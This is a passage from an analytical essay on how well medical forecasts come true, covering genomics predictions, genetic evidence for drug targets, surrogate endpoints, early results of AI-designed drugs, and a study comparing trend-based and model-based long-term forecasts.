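### The sceptics' mechanism

In July 2000, less than three weeks after President Clinton announced the draft genome, Neil Holtzman and Theresa Marteau published *Will Genetics Revolutionize Medicine?* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Holtzman, a paediatrician, had led a task force on genetic testing whose advice Collins had cited in his lecture. Marteau, a psychologist, studied how people respond to information about risk.

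They answered that genetics would not revolutionise the way doctors identify or prevent common diseases. Many people who carry a risky variant never develop the disease. Common diseases also depend on many genes and on diet, work and living conditions, so most variants change a person's risk only slightly. And doctors had limited ability to tailor treatment to a patient's genes.

Collins did not deny any of this. His lecture mentioned "the small effects of many genes", and he wanted a catalogue of common DNA variants to help find them. The two sides disagreed less about the biology than about how many genes were involved and how large their effects were. For diabetes, Collins and colleagues reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, each raising the risk slightly. Ten slight effects could hardly explain why diabetes runs so strongly in families, so either the effects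 were larger or there were far more genes. By 2024 researchers had linked more than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes.

Holtzman and Marteau therefore had the better mechanism for predicting disease. As of 2026, genetic tests have not transformed the prevention of common diseases. But because Holtzman and Marteau gave no date and did not define how much change would count as a revolution, we cannot say how close they came to being wrong.

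### Why common variants predict little

A variant that causes serious disease early in life tends to stay rare, because the people who carry it have fewer children. Most common variants have effects that are too weak, or appear too late in life, for natural selection to have removed the variants. Some rare variants predict disease well, such as the harmful versions of BRCA1 and BRCA2 that cause breast cancer, but most patients with common diseases don't carry one.

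John's lung cancer shows how much this matters. If six times the average is 40%, the average lifetime risk is about 6.7%. In 2008 three research groups found a common variant linked to lung cancer, and one copy of it multiplies the odds of the disease by about 1.3. For someone otherwise at average risk:

odds without the variant = 0.067 ÷ 0.933 = 0.072

odds with one copy = 0.072 × 1.3 = 0.093

risk with one copy = 0.093 ÷ 1.093 = 8.5%

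Out of 1,000 people with one copy of the variant, about 85 would develop lung cancer, compared with 67 out of 1,000 without it. A doctor would give both groups the same advice about smoking, which multiplies the risk by 20 to 100, depending on the type of lung cancer. The variant also acts partly through smoking, because it lies near genes for nicotine receptors and carriers tend to smoke more heavily.

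The first attempts to predict disease by testing many variants together were disappointing, even though this should work better than testing them individually. Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, described a study that combined 101 variants linked to heart disease and checked them against the health of 19,000 women over 12 years. The variants did not help predict who fell ill, and asking about family history worked better.

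Later scores use far more of the genome. In 2018 Amit Khera and colleagues combined 6.6 million variants into a score and found that 8% of people had at least three times everyone else's risk of coronary artery disease. Many of these people have no other obvious warning sign. Joyner and Paneth objected that genetic scores add little to the usual measures of heart risk, but the study they cited had tested only 53 variants. Their stronger objection is that a score that predicts disease is useful only if people who learn their scores then live longer or healthier lives, and researchers need trials to show that.

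### Were the steps slow or wrong?

Collins explained the delay by arguing that most steps were sound but slow. In 2010 he wrote that studies of common variants had found only a small fraction of the inherited risk, and he expected much of the rest to turn up as sequencing improved. He blamed the slow arrival of new drugs on long timelines, high failure rates and "exorbitant costs". He also wanted better education for doctors, privacy protection and insurance that paid for proven prevention.

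Collins was right that researchers would find more of the inherited risk. He expected cheap sequencing to reveal rare variants with larger effects, but much of the missing risk turned out to be in common variants whose effects were too weak for the early studies to detect. Finding these variants helped researchers understand disease, but it didn't give doctors the strong individual predictions that Collins had imagined for John.

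Collins also cited a saying that people overestimate the short-term effects of a technology and underestimate the long-term ones. This may be true of genomics, but forecasters can use it to excuse any forecast unless they state when the long term begins. Collins kept moving his own dates. In 2000 he expected a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years, or by 2020 at the latest. In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay in the next 10 to 20 years, which moved the end date to 2030. In *A genome story*, he set no deadline at all, hoping for a growing list of benefits over one or two decades, "or however long it takes".

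Joyner and Paneth thought the steps were wrong. They argued that every part of Collins's diagram had failed or succeeded only in a few niches. Trials that used genes to set the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, had shown no benefit. A randomised trial that matched cancer drugs to the genes in patients' tumours found no advantage over ordinary treatment. Gene therapy had helped people with a few rare diseases, at enormous cost.

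Their case is strongest on using genes to predict and prevent common disease. It is weaker on treatment. They wrote that the new genetic drugs for cystic fibrosis had "modest effects but huge costs". In October 2019, nine months after their review appeared, American regulators approved Trikafta, a combination of three drugs that corrects the faulty protein in about 90% of patients. It raised lung function by about 14 percentage points in its main trial, much more than the earlier drugs did, though it is also extremely expensive. The approval came thirty years after Collins and others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989.

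Joyner and Paneth also complained that the genome project had had no effect on life expectancy. That is a fair reply to anyone who promised an average life span of 90, but life expectancy is a poor test of whether individual drugs work. Even an excellent treatment for cystic fibrosis would barely change the average, because few people have the disease.

### Two completed pathways

Some discoveries did go all the way from a gene to a treatment. The table gives the dates for two of them.

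| Step | PCSK9 inhibitors, for high cholesterol | Casgevy, for sickle cell disease |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the gene's link to the condition | 2003 | 2007–2008 |
| They show what the gene does | 2003–2006 | 2008 |
| First patients or volunteers receive the treatment | By 2010 | 2019 |
| First approval | 2015 | 2023 |
| Time from discovery to approval | 12 years | About 16 years |

#### PCSK9 and cholesterol

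Marianne Abifadel, Catherine Boileau and colleagues studied French families with very high cholesterol and traced the cause to mutations in a gene called PCSK9 that made its protein too active. The protein destroys the receptors that the liver uses to remove LDL, the harmful form of cholesterol, from the blood.

Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues then looked for people with mutations that had the opposite effect. In 2006 they reported that 2.6% of the Black Americans in a long-running study had a variant that disabled one copy of PCSK9. These people had 28% less LDL and 88% less coronary heart disease over 15 years than those without such a variant. This natural experiment gave drug companies good reason to think that blocking PCSK9 would be safe and useful.

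Companies designed antibodies that block the protein, and regulators approved the first two in 2015. A trial of one, evolocumab, enrolled 27,564 patients who already had heart or artery disease and reported results in 2017. The drug reduced LDL by 59%, but over about two years 9.8% of patients taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 11.3% on placebo. Doctors had to treat about 67 people for about two years to prevent one event (1 ÷ 0.015), and the drug did not reduce deaths during the trial.

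The pathway correctly indicated the direction of the effect, but the natural experiment made the benefit look larger than patients could expect in the short term. People born with the variant have low cholesterol all their lives, whereas the patients had started treatment after decades of damage. Price also slowed adoption, because the drugs initially cost about $14,000 a year in the United States and insurers often refused to pay.

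Joyner and Paneth discounted this success because the clues came from rare families instead of large studies of the general population. This is a good criticism of the large studies, but not of Collins's 1999 diagram, because his lecture described the method of tracing a gene through families. The project's early maps were intended partly to speed up that method.

#### BCL11A and sickle cell disease

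Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, started with studies of common genetic variants. In the disease, a fault in adult haemoglobin bends red blood cells into a sickle shape. These cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. Scientists had known the exact fault since the 1950s, but that alone had not given them a way to repair it.

In 1948 the doctor Janet Watson suggested that newborn babies with sickle-cell disease stay well because they still have foetal haemoglobin, a different form that the body largely stops making after birth. In 2007 and 2008 researchers compared the genomes of people with more and less foetal haemoglobin, and found that common variants in the gene BCL11A affected the amount. Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and colleagues showed in 2008 that BCL11A keeps foetal haemoglobin switched off. In 2013 researchers located a stretch of DNA that controls BCL11A specifically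 in developing red blood cells, which gave them a place to cut without disabling the gene elsewhere in the body.

To make Casgevy, a company collects a patient's blood stem cells and cuts that stretch with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Doctors then use chemotherapy to clear the patient's bone marrow and return the edited cells. British regulators approved the treatment in November 2023, and American regulators did in December. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with long enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

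Nobody in 1999 could have named every step of this pathway, because CRISPR gene editing had not been invented. Collins's diagram included gene therapy, but this therapy depended on CRISPR, which came from research on bacteria. The treatment costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States, and hardly anyone can get it in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with sickle cell disease live. Collins was also right that access would remain unequal.

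#### What the sceptics missed

Holtzman and Marteau's mechanism explains why BCL11A and PCSK9 variants don't make useful screening tests for most people, but it doesn't show that the genes are poor drug targets. A variant's effect depends on how much it disturbs the gene, and a drug can disturb the gene much more. For example, common variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block change cholesterol by only a few per cent, while statins can lower LDL by 30–50%. Collins's slides from June 2010 listed "A modest odds ratio means it's not a good target" as a common misconception.

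The drug also works in people who don't carry the variant. Doctors choose patients for PCSK9 inhibitors mainly by their cholesterol and medical history, and don't need a genetic test. So the benefit came from the treatment part of Collins's diagram, without the personal prediction he had expected to come first. Genetic evidence has since become a useful guide for companies, because drugs with such support succeed more often.

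How wrong the sceptics were depends on how broadly one reads their article. Their conclusion was about identifying and preventing common diseases, so it didn't cover sickle cell disease, which is a single-gene disorder. PCSK9 inhibitors do prevent heart attacks, which counts against the sceptics, though the benefit so far is too modest to call a revolution. Anyone who took the article as a reason to expect few new treatments from genetics would have been badly wrong.

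### A treatment for one baby

In 2025, a baby received a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 without a working version of CPS1, a liver enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia. Severe forms of the disorder kill about half of affected babies in early infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia sequenced KJ's genes and found the mutations. Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues then designed a gene editor to correct one wrong letter in his DNA, tested it in cells and animals, and gave KJ the first dose in February 2025, about six months after the diagnosis.

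After further doses KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much of the medicine that removes ammonia. The result is impressive, but it comes from one child with no comparison group, and doctors will need years to learn how well the treatment lasts. It also depended on a disease with one known cause in the liver, which is unusually easy to reach because the particles that carry the editor collect there naturally.

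No company can run an ordinary trial of a treatment for a mutation that only one patient has. In November 2025 the American officials Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary therefore proposed a "plausible mechanism" route, under which regulators could approve such treatments after they succeed in several patients with different mutations. This could remove a bottleneck for many rare diseases, but it would do little for diabetes, which no single letter of DNA causes.

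### The price of reading a genome

Early forecasts about the cost of sequencing were too cautious, whereas forecasts about health were too optimistic. Around 2000 Collins predicted that sequencing a person's genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. In Global Agenda (2003) he called the same price one of his institute's "most audacious goals for the next decade". In 2010 he expected that price within three to five years.

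Illumina announced in 2014 that it had brought the cost of sequencing a human genome down to $1,000. By NHGRI's accounting, which includes staff, equipment and overheads, the cost was still a little under $1,500 in late 2015 and did not fall below $1,000 until about 2019. Collins's first forecast therefore put the date at least a decade too late. His 2010 forecast was correct by Illumina's figure and about four years too early by NHGRI's.

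Someone who had simply extended the trend would have made the same mistake as Collins in 2000. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives a cost of $95 million per genome in September 2001, and the institute estimated about $14 million for 2006. At that pace the cost halved every 1.8 years, so in 2006 the time left to reach $1,000 was

1.8 × log₂(14,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 25 years

which points to 2031. The trend then broke. In January 2008, NHGRI explains, its sequencing centres switched to new machines, and costs began to fall much faster than they would have at the pace of Moore's trend in computer chips. By 2022 a genome cost about $500. If the cost had only halved every two years since 2001, it would still have been around $70,000.

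Some people knew in advance about the mechanism behind the faster fall. The older method read a limited number of DNA fragments at a time, while the new machines read millions in parallel. In 2004 the institute began funding work on methods that might bring the cost down to $1,000. People who followed this work had good reason to expect costs to fall faster than before, although they could not have known which machine would succeed or exactly when.

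Sequencing became about 190,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022, and no measure of health improved nearly as much. Cheap sequencing helped doctors diagnose KJ and let researchers study millions of people. It did not shorten the two years that patients spent in the evolocumab trial, lower the price of Casgevy, or make John more likely to stop smoking.

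## Does knowing the mechanism predict which drugs will work?

Companies rarely test a drug in people unless they have a causal pathway in mind, in which the drug acts on some part of the body, usually a protein, and patients get better as a result. Companies have worked on tens of thousands of these ideas since 2000, and commercial databases record how far each one got. Medical researchers can therefore measure how much more often a forecast comes true when there is good evidence for its mechanism, which nobody could do for electricity or early computers.

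### How often drugs succeed

Drugs that look promising in cells and animals go through three phases of testing in people. In phase I, researchers give the drug to 20–100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients and get the first real sign of whether it works. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300–3,000 patients. Regulators then review the results.

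The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated how many drugs passed each stage between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Share that moved on | Drugs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 87 |
| Regulators' review | 90.6% | 79 |

By one estimate, about 8% of the drugs that entered human testing reached the market, and other estimates are closer to 10%. The success rate is lowest in phase II, when a company first learns whether its target matters in patients. Some of these failures had nothing to do with biology, because companies also drop drugs they don't expect to make money.

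Nearly all of the failed drugs had a plausible mechanism, so having one is very weak evidence that a new drug will work. To judge its chances, we need to know how strong the evidence for the mechanism is.

### Evidence from human genes

Inherited differences between people can provide strong evidence of this kind, as they did for PCSK9 inhibitors. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether drugs with genetic support generally succeed more often.

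They took drug programmes from a commercial database and sorted them into 29,476 pairs, each consisting of a target gene and a disease. Several drugs with the same target and disease counted as one pair. From genetic databases they collected 81,939 other pairs, each linking a gene to a disease or trait in people. A drug programme had genetic support if its gene appeared in both lists and the two conditions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on a measure of how similar medical terms are. By this standard, 7.3% of the programmes had support. Minikel and colleagues then calculated

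relative success = share of supported programmes that succeed ÷ share of unsupported programmes that succeed

Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to market as drugs without it. Genetic support made the least difference in phase I and usually the most in phases II and III. This makes sense because genetic evidence can show that a target matters in a disease, but not whether a particular molecule is safe, which is mainly what phase I tests.

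The advantage also depended on how sure researchers were that they had the right gene. For Mendelian diseases, which are caused by a fault in a single gene, relative success was 3.7. Studies of common diseases usually point to a stretch of DNA that contains several genes, and a computer model estimates which of them is responsible. Relative success rose as Minikel and colleagues raised the level of confidence they required in that estimate. The size of the variant's effect on the disease made no detectable difference, which supports Collins's point that a weak variant can still reveal a good target.

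Other researchers found a similar pattern. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, reported that genetic evidence more than doubled the rate of approval when the causal gene was clear. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* reported that approval was 2.84 times as likely for targets with a variant that probably damages the protein itself, but only 1.57 times as likely for targets with a variant that seemed to affect both the disease and the gene's activity.

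### Most supported programmes still fail

Suppose that 10% of all programmes succeed and 7% of programmes have genetic support. If p is the success rate without support, then

0.07 × 2.6p + 0.93 × p = 0.10

so p is about 9%, and the success rate with support is 2.6 × 9%, or about 23%. Out of 100 supported programmes, 77 still fail. Even with Mendelian evidence, at 3.7 × 9%, about two-thirds fail.

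Genetic support is more useful for choosing which drugs to develop than for forecasting whether each one will succeed. A company that wants ten successful drugs would have to start about 111 programmes without genetic support, but only 43 with it, which would save a great deal of money. A forecaster who gives every programme a 10% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.090. Giving 23% to supported programmes and 9% to the rest improves the score only to 0.089, because few programmes have support and most of those fail anyway.

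Genetic evidence is also a poor guide if someone starts from the genes instead of from drugs already in trials. Minikel and colleagues found that, of 19 genes that cause Mendelian forms of diabetes or related syndromes, four (21%) were targets of marketed drugs. Studies of common variants had linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes, but these added only three more targets of marketed drugs. Some of the other genes may still prove useful, since companies have tested only about 1% of all genetically supported pairs of genes and diseases. Finding out can take a long time, as programmes that started from human genetics took an average of 21 years to go from the genetic discovery to approval.

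### Could selection explain the advantage?

Researchers discovered most of the genetic evidence after the drug programmes had begun. This makes one kind of bias less likely, because companies can't have put extra effort into a programme because of evidence they didn't have. But it also means the studies mostly didn't test what happens when a company uses genetics to choose its targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review of methods in this field, therefore describes the gain from doing so as unclear. The best evidence on this comes from King and colleagues, who found that Mendelian evidence predicted later successes.

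Part of the advantage may arise because some diseases are easier both to treat and to study genetically. This can't explain the whole result, because Minikel and colleagues found an advantage within nearly every area of medicine, and it was more than twofold in 11 of 17. The evidence from common variants may also be partly circular, since the model used to pick the responsible gene was trained partly on known drug targets. The Mendelian evidence doesn't depend on that model, and its advantage is larger.

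Good genetic evidence therefore probably raises a drug's chances of success, and a reasonable estimate is that it roughly doubles them. The exact figure of 2.6 is less certain.

### The heart drugs that raised deaths

In the 1980s many doctors gave drugs for irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. The reasoning was simple:

1. A heart attack damages the muscle, which then often produces extra beats.
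2. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, usually when the heart goes into a fatal rhythm.
3. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats.
4. Patients who take them will therefore be less likely to die.

Good evidence supported the first three steps. Some doctors were so confident of the fourth that they thought it unethical to give patients a placebo.

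The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested the fourth step. The researchers first gave patients the drugs and then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, which favoured the drugs. They stopped giving encainide and flecainide in 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. In the full results, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

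The likely explanation is that extra beats were mainly a sign of a badly damaged heart, so suppressing them did little to protect the patient. The drugs also slowed electrical signals through the heart muscle, which can start a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart. The third step was correct, but the pathway left out this second effect.

### Surrogate endpoints

The number of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint. It stood in for survival, as bone density stands in for fractures. Amodei, Javorsky and Teslo want regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints because trials that use them can be shorter.

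A surrogate can predict death very well in untreated patients and still be misleading about whether a drug prevents it. The statistician Ross Prentice explained in 1989 that the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome must also pass through the surrogate. Extra heartbeats failed this test because the drugs also affected survival by another route.

The cholesterol drug torcetrapib failed in a similar way. It raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72% and lowered the harmful kind by 25%. But a trial of about 15,000 people was stopped early, in 2006, and 93 people taking the drug died, compared with 59 of those not taking it. The drug also raised blood pressure, which the cholesterol measurements could not show. Other surrogates have worked well, such as the amount of HIV in the blood, which is a good guide to whether a treatment will keep patients alive.

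For rentosertib, the AI-designed drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), the surrogate is lung capacity. Patients who lose it quickly tend to die sooner, and regulators approved earlier IPF drugs for slowing that loss. Lung capacity is a more direct measure of the disease than extra heartbeats were. But even if the phase III trial succeeds, doctors won't know whether patients on rentosertib live longer.

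### What counts as good evidence of a mechanism?

Cases like the heart drugs led many supporters of evidence-based medicine to rank reasoning from mechanisms far below randomised trials. The philosopher Jeremy Howick collected examples of treatments that doctors adopted because of a mechanism but that proved useless or harmful. In one, doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs to keep them from choking on vomit, but the position raised the risk of cot death.

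Howick still thought that reasoning from mechanisms could count as evidence if it met two conditions. Researchers must know every important step between the treatment and the patient's outcome. They must also allow for the body's complexity, since a treatment may have several effects and may not work every time. The case for the heart drugs met neither condition, because nobody had shown that preventing extra beats prevents deaths, and supporters hadn't allowed enough for the drugs' other effects.

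In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers normally need evidence both that it makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects the two. Their supporters often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in Vienna in 1847 that far fewer women died after childbirth if doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. Many of his colleagues rejected this, partly because he couldn't explain it by a mechanism they accepted.

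The obvious objection is that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know how. Aspirin relieved pain for more than 70 years before John Vane explained its action in 1971. Defenders of Russo and Williamson reply that researchers need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not of its details, and that a large, well-run trial can provide this. This reply keeps the principle intact but makes it much less demanding, since one good trial may then satisfy both of its requirements.

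For forecasts, the disagreement matters less than it might seem. Before a drug's first trial nobody has direct evidence that it makes a difference to patients, so a forecaster has only base rates and evidence about mechanisms to work with. Veli-Pekka Parkkinen and colleagues, including Russo and Williamson, published a practical guide to judging such evidence in 2018, *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*. Its main tests are roughly these:

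- Write down the important features of the mechanism and look for evidence about each one, including evidence against it.
- Check whether different research methods, with different weaknesses, support the same feature.
- Look for other mechanisms that could cancel or reverse the effect.
- If the evidence comes from animals or from a different group of people, check that the mechanism works in the same way in the patients who will get the treatment.

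The guide then grades each claim on a scale that runs from "established" through "speculative" to "ruled out".

These tests help to explain why genetic evidence predicts success better than a plausible story does. This evidence comes from people, so nobody has to assume that mice are similar enough to humans. Researchers also observe the disease itself, so the result includes every route by which the gene affects it, even unknown ones. But a drug may not have the same effects as a gene variant, because patients may start taking it late in life, as with PCSK9 inhibitors, and it may also act on other proteins.

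### Why molecules are easier for AI than targets

A new drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the target is wrong. In an essay for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, Santoro (2026) argued that AI has largely solved the first problem but done little about the second.

A chemist designing a molecule needs to know whether it will hold together, bind to the target and be tolerated by the body. The rules of chemistry apply to all molecules, laboratories have published millions of measurements to learn from, and a chemist can often check a prediction about binding within weeks. Chemists can do much of the search on a computer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a project that tested 138 million molecules against a single protein in simulation, using about 44,000 hours of processor time, or about two days on a computer with 1,000 cores.

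To choose a target, a researcher needs to know whether blocking a particular protein will change the course of a disease in people. As Javorsky pointed out, biology has no short set of rules for working this out, and the only conclusive check is a trial that lasts for years. There are also few successes to learn from. Minikel and colleagues counted 1,806 target-disease pairs for which a drug had ever reached the market, and 42 targets accounted for 39% of them. Failed trials provide more examples, but they don't always show whether the problem was the target or the molecule.

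Santoro concluded that AI has improved the cheap part of drug development. By his figures, a phase I trial costs about $4 million on average, a phase II trial about $13 million, and a phase III trial $20 million and often far more.

This is right about many diseases, but sometimes the main obstacle is finding a molecule that works. Researchers knew for decades that mutations in the gene KRAS drive many cancers, but the KRAS protein is so smooth that chemists couldn't find a place for a drug to attach. In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory discovered a hidden pocket in one mutant form, and effective drugs followed. A newer drug, daraxonrasib, attaches to the active form of the protein with the help of another protein in the cell. In a phase III trial in pancreatic cancer, patients who took it lived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.6 months for the other patients. The FDA (the American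 drug regulator) approved it in August 2026.

Chemists achieved this mostly with laboratory work and older kinds of computation. But KRAS shows what AI could contribute even if it only designed better molecules. AI could help most with diseases for which researchers already have a well-supported target but no good way to reach it.

### The early record of AI-designed drugs

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) published the first count of results. At companies that had built their research around AI, 80–90% of molecules succeeded in phase I and about 40% in phase II. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, the phase I figure came from 21 successes among 24 molecules.

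The phase I success rate is well above the usual 40–65%, but AI may not be the only reason. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes dealt with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

Santoro called the 40% phase II success rate ordinary for the industry, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* counted it as an improvement over a current average of 29%. Only ten trials had finished, which is too few to settle the disagreement. If four of ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. This result would not be surprising whether AI had made phase II success twice as likely or had no effect.

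If AI improves only phase I, the benefit is still worth having. Suppose that 87.5% of molecules pass phase I and the later rates in the table above stay the same:

0.875 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 13%

This compares with 8% for ordinary drugs. To get the much larger gains Amodei hopes for, AI would also have to raise the phase II success rate, which depends mainly on choosing better targets.

Several setbacks since then have involved that choice. The company Recursion used AI to pick REC-994 for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, but stopped the programme in 2025 when early signs of a benefit didn't last. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics had identified with AI, failed to get beyond an early trial. Safety can still be a problem. IntuitionLabs reported that Schrödinger, a company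 that designs drugs with computer simulations, halted a cancer drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment.

### Late-stage trials in 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The table shows three that have reached phase III, with details mostly from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

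| Drug | Was the target already well supported? | What did AI do? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Yes | Machine learning and physics simulations assessed over 13,000 compounds | Succeeded in phase III; FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Yes | Improved an antibody so that it binds tightly and lasts longer | Two phase III trials under way |
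| Rentosertib, for IPF | No | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase III trial began in September |

#### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib did very well in its two main trials, which had 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya, *Q&A*, 2026). Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 61% and 52% of patients on the drug had improved by at least 90% on a standard scale, compared with 4–5% of those on placebo and 16–17% of those on an older pill.

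It is debatable whether this counts as a success for AI. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, relied heavily on physics simulations, and its head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". AI also didn't find the target, an enzyme called TYK2. Genetic studies had shown that people with less active versions of it are less likely to get psoriasis, and another TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, had done well in trials before Nimbus identified its compound in 2020.

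Better molecular design still made a large difference between two drugs that block the same enzyme. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) describes a direct comparison in which 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu.

#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose targets, because Insilico used AI both to choose the target, TNIK, and to design the drug. The AI chose TNIK largely from patterns of gene activity. These patterns are weaker evidence than inherited variants, because a disease can change a gene's activity even if the gene didn't cause the disease.

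The phase IIa result is also less certain than the averages suggest. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients who took the highest daily dose all at once gained an average of 98 ml in lung capacity, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 186 ml. The interval for placebo ran from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml. A rough calculation from these figures puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with an interval from about −11 to 249 ml, so it could still be due to chance. *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) notes that only 12 of the 18 patients on this dose completed the trial and that some patients dropped out because of liver problems.

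Multiplying the success rates for phase III and regulators' review gives a base rate for rentosertib's approval:

0.578 × 0.906 = 52%

Most drugs in that sample had probably been through larger phase II trials than rentosertib, whose target also lacks the kind of genetic support that raises a drug's chances. Both facts are reasons to put the probability below 52%, perhaps at 35–45%, although nobody has measured how much to subtract for either.

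## Do causal models beat trends in long-term forecasts?

Forecasts about whole technologies or societies have no record like the thousands of comparable results from drug trials. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) tried to build one for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and compared forecasters who extended trends with those who used models.

### Sixteen documents and 435 forecasts

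Carie Mullins and other analysts at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The documents included United Nations studies of population, NASA studies of space technology, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, and Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, which Albright had already scored. They could establish what had happened for 435 of the forecasts.

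A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. In 1972, for example, *The Limits to Growth* predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and passed 380 around 2005. The forecast was about five years early, but it still passes because 30% of 28 years is 8.4 years.

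Mullins left out twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years and compared the methods on the rest. The table omits two minor methods because they had only seven and eight forecasts.

| Method | Documents | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event happened at all | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 3 | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 1 | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
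| Models | 5 | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 4 | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

A quantitative trend extends a measured series. A model links several quantities with equations, so that, for example, population growth raises the demand for food. Some of these equations describe causes, while others only capture past correlations, so "models" only roughly correspond to forecasts that specify a causal pathway.

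### Trends against models

Quantitative trends clearly did better than scenarios and expert opinion, but their lead over models was less certain. If trends and models were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of trends would appear by chance about one time in ten (p = 0.10).

Models had a slightly smaller timing error than trends. Mullins treated this difference as real, based on a nonstandard test that subtracted the ends of one confidence interval from the ends of another. The two intervals overlap almost completely, at 3.8 to 6.3 years for models and 4.3 to 6.6 for trends. A standard test in the appendix found no detectable difference. The timing errors also cover only events that happened, so a method incurs no penalty for predicting events that never occurred.

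The success rate for trends depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, in which 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded. In the other two documents that used quantitative trends, 19 of 50 succeeded, or 38%, the same rate as for models. According to the study's notes, each forecast in the NASA document came from one person researching that technology. The best results for trends therefore came from specialists extending trends in their own fields, and we can't tell how much of their success came from the method and how much from their knowledge.

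The expert forecasts have the same problem in reverse. Almost all of them came from a single 1964 RAND study, and some were so loosely worded that they seemed to have come true already. One predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. The low score may therefore be due more to flaws in that study than to experts' forecasting ability.

The methods were also used on different subjects. Only 18% of forecasts about the economy succeeded, compared with 41% of those about population, and about 90% of the economic forecasts came from scenarios and models. Trends might have done just as badly on the same questions.

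Finally, the statistical tests treat each forecast as independent. But a single document supplied 76 of them, and authors who misjudge economic growth will get many related forecasts wrong. The p-values therefore understate the uncertainty, including in the comparisons where trends did better.

### Did every method beat guessing?

The experts succeeded 17% of the time, less often than the 21% expected from an uninformed guess, yet Mullins concluded that every method was more accurate than guessing. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, then tested whether its results were bad enough to reject that assumption. None were, but failing to prove that experts are worse than guessing is not evidence that they are better.

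Reversing the test supports the conclusion for both kinds of trend, for models and for scenarios. If these methods had been no better than guessing, each would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so well. The test doesn't support the conclusion for experts. An appendix table covering all 435 forecasts, including the twelve extreme misses that Mullins later removed, gives experts a success rate of 15% and a p-value of 0.04, so by the usual 5% standard they did worse than guessing.

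The figure of 21% is itself doubtful. Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which gives

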